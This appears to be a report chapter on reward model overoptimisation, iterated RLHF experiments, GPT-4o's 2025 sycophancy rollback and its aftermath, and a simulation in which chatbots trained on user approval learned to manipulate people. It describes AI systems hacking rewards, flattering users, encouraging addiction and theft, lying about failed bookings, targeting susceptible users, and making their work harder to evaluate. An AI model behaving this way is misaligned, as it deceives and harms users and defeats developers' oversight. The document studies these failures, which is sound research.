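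Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also leaves out systems that affect what the person sees. If the person learns about b from the robot's own reports, adding b to the objective adds only the reported level of b. The robot may be able to raise that level without raising b itself, as with the coding assistant whose test reports nobody checks. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent gains more from making its work harder to evaluate than from improving it. They give a partial argument but say they have not proved it.

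### How small an error can be enough

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updating result also assumes that the objective correctly values everything it includes. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a different fault, in which the reward covers every state but gives some credit for progress towards a goal as well as for the goal itself.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability and enters an intermediate state, where it loses one point. From there it can move on to the goal, which is worth M points, and then return to the common state. The worst possible behaviour is to stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, which gives an average reward of −1 per step.

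Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 at each step. The best behaviour is to always move on, which earns an average of about 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1 but is otherwise correct. Under this reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 1 point per step and moving on earns about 0.99. The two-point error therefore makes the agent stay, which is the worst behaviour under the true reward.

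Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion leads to the worst behaviour in their example if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They also show how ordinary reward learning can produce the confusion. People who compare two short clips of behaviour often prefer the one that seems more likely to lead to a good outcome. The standard Bradley-Terry fit assumes they judged only what happened in the clip, so it credits the current state with success that people expect later. Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number.

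The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues accept that their definition is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar problems wherever an agent can reach a goal only rarely but can endlessly repeat a step towards it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

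This is a problem for updating because a tiny change in the reward can completely change the behaviour. If the learned reward gave the intermediate state 0.98 points, the agent would move on and behave perfectly, but at 1 point it never leaves. A reward model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how long a developer can safely wait before the next check. An equally small change can fix the behaviour, provided the developer finds the state with the wrong score.

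Marklund and colleagues doubt that such repairs would be enough. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who are treated by resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the therapist is rewarded for each short period of resistance, it may keep prompting short ones and never cure the patient, since a cured patient provides no further reward. A responsible provider would notice and fix this, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step that needs its own fix. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, does not settle whether continual updating could prevent catastrophe with far more capable systems.

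## Retraining reward models in rounds: the AlpacaFarm experiment

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that timely updates can keep an incomplete objective useful, but not how much a round of retraining helps a real language model. Measuring that requires knowing how training against a fixed reward model goes wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account.

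### The overoptimisation curve

Asking people about every response would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the "gold reward", as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which responses it scored higher. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked both that reward model's score and the gold reward.

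The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With this method, the gold reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the average gold reward, set to zero for the starting policy and measured in standard deviations. The distance d is how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses. At a KL divergence of 1, the new policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as likely as they were under the starting policy. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

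Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.1. The gold reward rises to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, then falls back to its starting value at d = 10. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before any optimisation. A developer who watched only the small reward model's score would probably miss the peak, because that score tends to keep rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With 60,000 responses, best-of-n reaches a distance of only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning can go much further, and its curve has a slightly different form, R = d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model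 does not avoid overoptimization.

InstructGPT's training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why old comparisons miss new exploits

A reward model learns from responses an earlier policy wrote. As training changes the policy, it starts to write responses unlike any the raters compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

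In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling assistant against a fixed reward model built from psychologists' preferences. Almost none of its replies began with "Okay" at first, but about 60 per cent did by the end. A second model, trained to write stories, put the word "galactic" in nearly all of them, whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, so psychologists who compared the early replies had no reason to mark it down, and the fault became visible only after the policy had overused it.

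The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the latest policy and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues, as well as later researchers, credit this practice to a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Bai's team used it because their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring responses, for which they had little data.

Gao and colleagues estimated that if a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is higher by βd log k than with a single reward model. On the reinforcement learning curve, again with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single reward model falls to zero at a distance of about 7.4. Covering the same distance in two rounds leaves a gain of 2.56, three rounds leave 4.06 and four leave 5.12, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The estimate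 assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. They left both assumptions for others to check.

### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran an experiment to find out whether repeating the whole process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in rounds removes overoptimisation, postpones it or produces a new form of it each time.

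The experiment used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback, which has 52,000 instructions, such as sorting "Chair, Knife, Fork" into furniture and kitchen items. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, already fine-tuned on example answers. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some later runs. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human preference. It chose the better answer in each comparison and supplied the gold score for the final results.

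In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the judge picked the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps, testing the policy along the way on 2,000 unseen instructions. They repeated nearly every configuration eight times with different random seeds.

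Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design Wolf and colleagues tried. They plot the decrease as curves and give no percentage for each round. The clearest figures are for policies that had moved far from the original model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 (a distance of about 14) and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept a positive score at such distances.

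The reward model's scores matched the judge's better on average than across the full distribution. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions, the mismatch grew again at large distances in every round, though fastest in the first. A reward model can therefore agree with the judge on average and still be wrong about the unusual responses that training tends to produce.

### What to carry over between rounds

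Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the process. The first was the data used to train each reward model, which was either the newest 1,000 comparisons, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or all the comparisons collected so far. Training on all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

This result partly reflects the amount of data, since by the fourth round the reward model that kept everything had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models of every size they tried barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But the runs that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round with no more data, so fresh comparisons seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same. Keeping the old comparisons is safe only if their labels were sound, because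 reused training data can carry an error from one model to the next, as OpenAI found with its GPT-5 series.

The second choice was which reward function to optimise. Wolf and colleagues tried the latest reward model alone, the average score of all the reward models so far, the lowest of their scores, and a single model made by averaging their weights. With the smaller reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat the latest model alone. With the larger ones, optimising the average or lowest score gave much better results, close to those from keeping all the data.

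The starting point of each new policy mattered at least as much. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was more reliable than continuing from the previous round's policy or starting from a blend of that policy and the model it had started from. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted, using comparisons sampled in the same way, improved every round. Blending gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

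Training with a better reward model does not necessarily repair a policy that a worse one has already damaged. One reason is that long training makes a policy's responses less varied, so it produces fewer alternatives that the new reward model could score higher. This suggests retraining from an earlier checkpoint with the corrected reward model rather than continuing to train the faulty policy, although each restart discards anything useful the policy learned after that checkpoint.

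Gao and colleagues' estimate adds up the distances from each round, which works only if each round continues from the last policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, that option failed. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted diminishing returns, but their estimate does not cover the procedure that produced the best results.

There is also no guarantee that further rounds would converge. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem under which repeated retraining converges on a stable reward model, one that would not change if retrained on the behaviour it produces. The theorem requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. That condition generally fails for reinforcement learning, much as it failed in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example.

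### Later work on retraining

Baldo and colleagues tested a more targeted repair on their counselling assistant. While training it, they had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions in one reply. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply had none of these habits and the other had at least one, added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, and trained a new reward model.

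When the assistant was trained against the new reward model, its score on a separate benchmark of mental health conversations again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the exploits were not on the list. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, at 78.5 and 78.6 per cent, so that test did not show how well either would work in training.

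This is a serious qualification, but it does not contradict Wolf and colleagues, who also saw overoptimisation return in every round. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once. They also chose the preferred replies partly by their high scores from the old reward model, and did not ask psychologists to compare the new replies. This may have preserved some of the old model's errors. Their data are private, and most of the team work for Sword Health, a company that would benefit from the alternative they propose.

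That alternative corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and can add a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. After 200 steps, the assistant trained this way scored 3.80 on the benchmark, against 3.37 for the one trained on the reward model alone. The method still can't penalise a habit until it has appeared in several responses, but it does so before the assistant is released to users.

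Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even make reward model errors worse. In their mathematical model, the current policy's responses supply all the data for the next reward model. The policy therefore influences how it will be scored later, and ordinary training doesn't account for this influence. If the policy exploits an error in the reward model, the new data fills with similar responses, and retraining on them can reinforce the error. This formalizes the co-adaptation that Wang and colleagues hypothesized.

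The proofs assume that each reward model has a single best fit to its data, which is a strong simplification for a neural network. In Gauthier and colleagues' small-scale experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. That fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that larger reward models did better. Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds may also offer some protection against collapse, since the current policy then supplies only part of the data.

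### Fresh comparisons or more comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggests that even a company with millions of users would gain little just by collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the highest gold reward a policy can reach grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula fitted closely in tests with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. If the gain in reward were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, 300,000 comparisons would produce a gain only about 40 per cent larger than 600 comparisons, despite being 500 times as many.

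Their result applies when all the comparisons come from a fixed starting policy, and they leave other ways of collecting comparisons to future work. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested a system that updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons, so the labels always concern recent behaviour. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched conventional training on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. They project that a million comparisons would match conventional training on a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

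Part of the gain comes from choosing pairs of responses whose comparison would be especially informative, rather than from the freshness of the labels. Asghari and colleagues also report that earlier methods of continuous updating improved for a while and then collapsed, so recent labels alone are not enough to keep frequent updating stable. Their own system avoids the collapse by adding a small constant to the training signal.

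### A judge that is always available

Wolf and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that retraining can reduce overoptimisation, but its design meant that two steps of the correction loop required almost no effort. The judge saw the newest policy's answers in every round and labelled them on request. Nobody had to notice a problem, work out which responses showed it or persuade a user to report it.

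The judge was also consistent. InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another, but random disagreement is probably the smaller problem, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over enough comparisons. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of their labels, the gains still grew in much the same way, although the fit was a little looser.

Retraining brings the reward model closer to its judge, so it does not remove mistakes that raters share. If real raters prefer flattering answers, each new round teaches the reward model that preference more accurately. In this experiment the judge's opinion was correct by definition, so it could not show this problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the gap between labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their set-up, and it also applies to Wolf and colleagues' simulated judge.

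The models were also small, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. The experiment also left out the harm a flawed model could do before the next round. Wolf and colleagues' failed policies answered only benchmark instructions, whereas a released model would keep answering users while its developer collected new comparisons.

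## GPT-4o's sycophancy: the April 2025 rollback and what remained

The simulated judge in Wolf and colleagues' experiment was right by definition, but when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on real users' clicks in early 2025, those users favored flattery. OpenAI withdrew the resulting update in less than a week and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The version it restored was also somewhat sycophantic, and it remained ChatGPT's default model until August.

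Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. OpenAI found that after this update, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### Five days in April

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. Over the following year, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each combining many small changes that staff had first tested separately. OpenAI began releasing the April update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day.

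Users complained right away. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

After watching early usage and user feedback for two days, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This reduced the flattery but, without retraining, left the model's learned habits in place. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a Tuesday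 afternoon post quoted by Fortune that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users should get it later that day.

This was fast for a post-release correction. Users exposed the fault almost immediately, and OpenAI recognised it within three days and partly repaired it the same night. The speed mattered because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

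### The cause OpenAI gave

In its first account, published the same week as the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a more specific account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

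Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points. Moving ten percentage points of weight to user feedback narrows the gap to 0.1, but the honest answer still wins. Two such changes together put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, which a developer who tested each change separately would miss.

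OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it gave no weights and no results from removing the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams that examined the update similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The explanation is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know, but outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

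User approval had shaped GPT-4o well before April. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on thumbs-up data for the first time. But OpenAI's first account describes such signals as part of how the company normally teaches its models, which suggests that it wasn't the first time. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, attributes the model's sycophancy partly to an internal shift towards relying on user feedback.

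OpenAI internally called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", according to the full article, which Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on which ones they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Engineers kept using these preference signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

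These details come from unnamed people who worked on the model. If they are right, the April update was an extreme case of something OpenAI had been doing for at least a year, and rolling back one version could not remove it.

### Why the checks before release missed it

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed tests covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and a model that flatters an ordinary user would pass them.

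OpenAI could have foreseen this gap. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. It had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. Users preferred the responses of the one known internally as HH, which became the April update, and were more likely to come back the next day.

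Only the least formal check picked up a problem. OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model and judge how it feels, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this model seemed slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the metrics and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal test, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been talking about sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Either way, the company had a warning before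 release and discounted it.

The A/B test failed because it was not an independent check, and its size had little to do with the failure. It measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which closely resemble the signals OpenAI had trained on. Choosing the best-liked of several candidates then optimises further in the same direction, much like best-of-n selection applied to whole models. This kind of feedback helped cause the error and then, instead of revealing it, helped get the model released.

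The A/B test is awkward for the argument that developers should learn from use, because it was already a small release to real users and its results favored the sycophantic update. A different kind of feedback eventually led to the rollback, when people described what was wrong and posted examples. The most vocal users hated the update, even though the average tester had liked it. A developer who looked only at average approval might have left it in place.

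OpenAI concluded that its evaluations will not catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems of tone. That is true, but its own testers had noticed this problem before release. After release, the evidence from the public was too strong for the company to override with its metrics.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI's two accounts contained a long list of changes. The main ones were to:

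- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its other tests and experiments
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
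- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
- change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily

There is good evidence that OpenAI widened its tests. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models, which already covered self-harm and suicide. OpenAI also said that GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less sycophantic than its predecessor.

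The promise about blocking launches is harder to judge, since outsiders rarely learn of a blocked launch. Schechner and colleagues report that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. That resembles the April decision, but the employees' reasons may have been unrelated to the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's record on user feedback is mixed. The company says it adjusted its training so that feedback would not have too much influence on later models. In December 2025, however, Altman told staff that the company's priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave topping LM Arena as an example of what this should achieve. Schechner and colleagues write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now enjoy its benefits. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the effect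 on daily use as a "wow" bump.

OpenAI had promised to reweight user feedback, not to stop using it, so the memo did not break that promise. A spokeswoman said the company balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing. But LM Arena measures which of two answers a visitor immediately prefers, so it is a poor guide to long-term satisfaction, and a company that aims to top its rankings has a reason to let the old weights gradually return.

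### The version that came back

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG rather than an earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy yet, so it had no standard way to check GG for the problem.

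OpenAI had received signs of trouble before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of psychological distress, so the company could not see how common the conversations described in the emails were.

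These emails pointed to a harm that is slower than flattery and harder to notice. OpenAI uses the term emotional reliance for an attachment to the model that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It can develop even if no single reply is bad. A lonely user may get a kind answer every evening for two months, rate each one highly, and gradually stop calling friends. Measured by thumbs-up clicks or return visits, this person looks like a success. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", but people also return when they cannot stop using it.

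OpenAI already had reason to doubt that heavy use was a sign of benefit. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in late 2024 and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

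OpenAI took much longer to address the remaining problems than it had to fix the April update. GPT-5 arrived more than three months after the rollback, and OpenAI's main update on emotional distress followed in October, about seven months after the first emails. Long conversations remained a weak point. After a lawsuit in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade over many exchanges, and in a later post it described recognising risks that only become clear over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

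### Counting users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some overlap.

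Such small shares are difficult to measure. Suppose that 700 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so most of the flags would be false alarms. The measured share would be 0.16 per cent, more than twice the true share of 0.07 per cent. OpenAI accepts that small differences in method can change its figures considerably.

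The estimates also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough that any service of this size will have users who experience them. OpenAI made the estimates after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and without a comparable count from the spring, nobody can tell whether the sycophantic versions raised the numbers. Altman has said serious problems affect a very small percentage of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest 5 to 15 per cent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

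OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores on deliberately difficult conversations. For emotional reliance, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 responded acceptably in about 51 per cent of cases and the October version in 98 per cent. For mental health, the score rose from 27 to 93 per cent. These scores are useful for comparing models but do not describe ordinary use, because the conversations were far harder than everyday ones.

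The August scores are still striking because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had presented GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement on emotional reliance. GPT-5 may well have been better than GPT-4o, but its low score on tests that OpenAI built later suggests that a developer can miss a lot when it declares a problem fixed before it has a demanding test for it.

The October scores may instead overstate progress, as tends to happen when the same written definitions of good and bad behaviour are used to teach a model and to track its performance, as OpenAI did. Clinicians who compared the October model's answers with GPT-4o's found 42 per cent fewer undesired responses on emotional reliance and 39 per cent fewer on psychosis and similar conditions. These improvements are substantial but much smaller than those in OpenAI's scores, although the two kinds of test used different conversations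 and different earlier models. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Researchers outside OpenAI also found progress. In October, Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and judged the newer model better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found a similar improvement in simulated crises, but said GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

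### Users who did not want the repair

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments from Japanese and English speakers, including one from a Japanese user who wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." OpenAI reversed the withdrawal for paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

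Users demanded a rollback in April, but four months later they demanded the return of a model whose faults OpenAI had just tried to correct, and no public complaint was strong enough to counter them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers this a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The paper suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement of the new model's abilities.

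Attachment to GPT-4o seems to explain only part of the protest against its withdrawal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of attachment or companionship in 402 of them, or 27 per cent. Others had practical objections. Some had spent a long time adapting the model to their work and lost it without notice, and many paying customers wanted to choose their own tools. These people had a reasonable complaint about how OpenAI withdrew the model, and the company could have addressed it by giving more notice. But longer notice would also have kept the faulty model in use, including by the people most attached to it.

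The protest also affected OpenAI's later decisions. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily active users by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and ChatGPT could be a friend again. Users could now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, feedback about GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

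A model can be warm without agreeing with everything. But a developer that responds to users' complaints about coldness is again training on what users like, and it has to tell warmth from sycophancy with tests it built only recently.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, nine and a half months after the rollback. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which would be hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of daily users. The figure probably understates demand, since The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

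### Established causes and alleged harms

OpenAI attributes the April update's sycophancy to its reward signals. The broader claim that training on user preferences made GPT-4o too eager to please, beyond that one update, depends on Schechner and colleagues' unnamed sources, although Altman's remark about earlier updates is consistent with it. Neither OpenAI nor the journalists have shown that a reward signal caused any particular person's crisis or death.

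Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager they describe, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025. He died in April, before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update cannot explain anything the chatbot told him. The cases show that the model sometimes encouraged delusions and failed people in danger, but they cannot be used to calculate how often this happened, and they do not show what would have happened with a less agreeable model.

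IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) counted at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026. In one filed that month, Kristie Carrier alleges that OpenAI's deliberate design decisions put engagement ahead of safety and steered her daughter Alice towards suicide. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* covers another case, in which a family alleges that their son died after following GPT-4o's advice on combining drugs. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

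In the most recent of these cases, the parents of Bowen Wan allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and to hide this from her doctors (Black Enterprise, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*, 2026). She died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. If a court accepts the allegation, the harm came more than nine months after OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a fault in GPT-4o, and while a safer default model was available.

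These are allegations, and even if a court upheld one, it might find only that the product was defective or that OpenAI failed to warn people, which would not identify the training signal responsible. Drug advice and encouragement of suicide could also come from gaps in safety training, safeguards that weaken in long conversations, or the model's memory of earlier chats. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their reward, which they can do with simulated users but not with people in crisis.

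## Training on user approval in simulation: harm that ratings do not show

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots only on the approval of simulated users. The chatbots began to encourage addiction and theft and to lie about failed bookings, as their approval ratings rose. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded such behaviour, the chatbots learned to identify those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

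### Four settings and a simulated thumbs-up

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Williams and colleagues put it in four settings:

- **Therapy.** A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, and wants encouragement to continue.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
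- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that gives away their political views.

In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which doesn't need two answers to the same prompt and so suits this data, then made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The cycle repeated with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

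Like Wolf and colleagues' experiment, this simulation gave the developer fresh feedback on the latest policy in every round. Here the feedback made things worse because the ratings themselves were flawed.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost every setting. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medicine to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to keep colleagues from noticing. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

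### Singling out two users in a hundred

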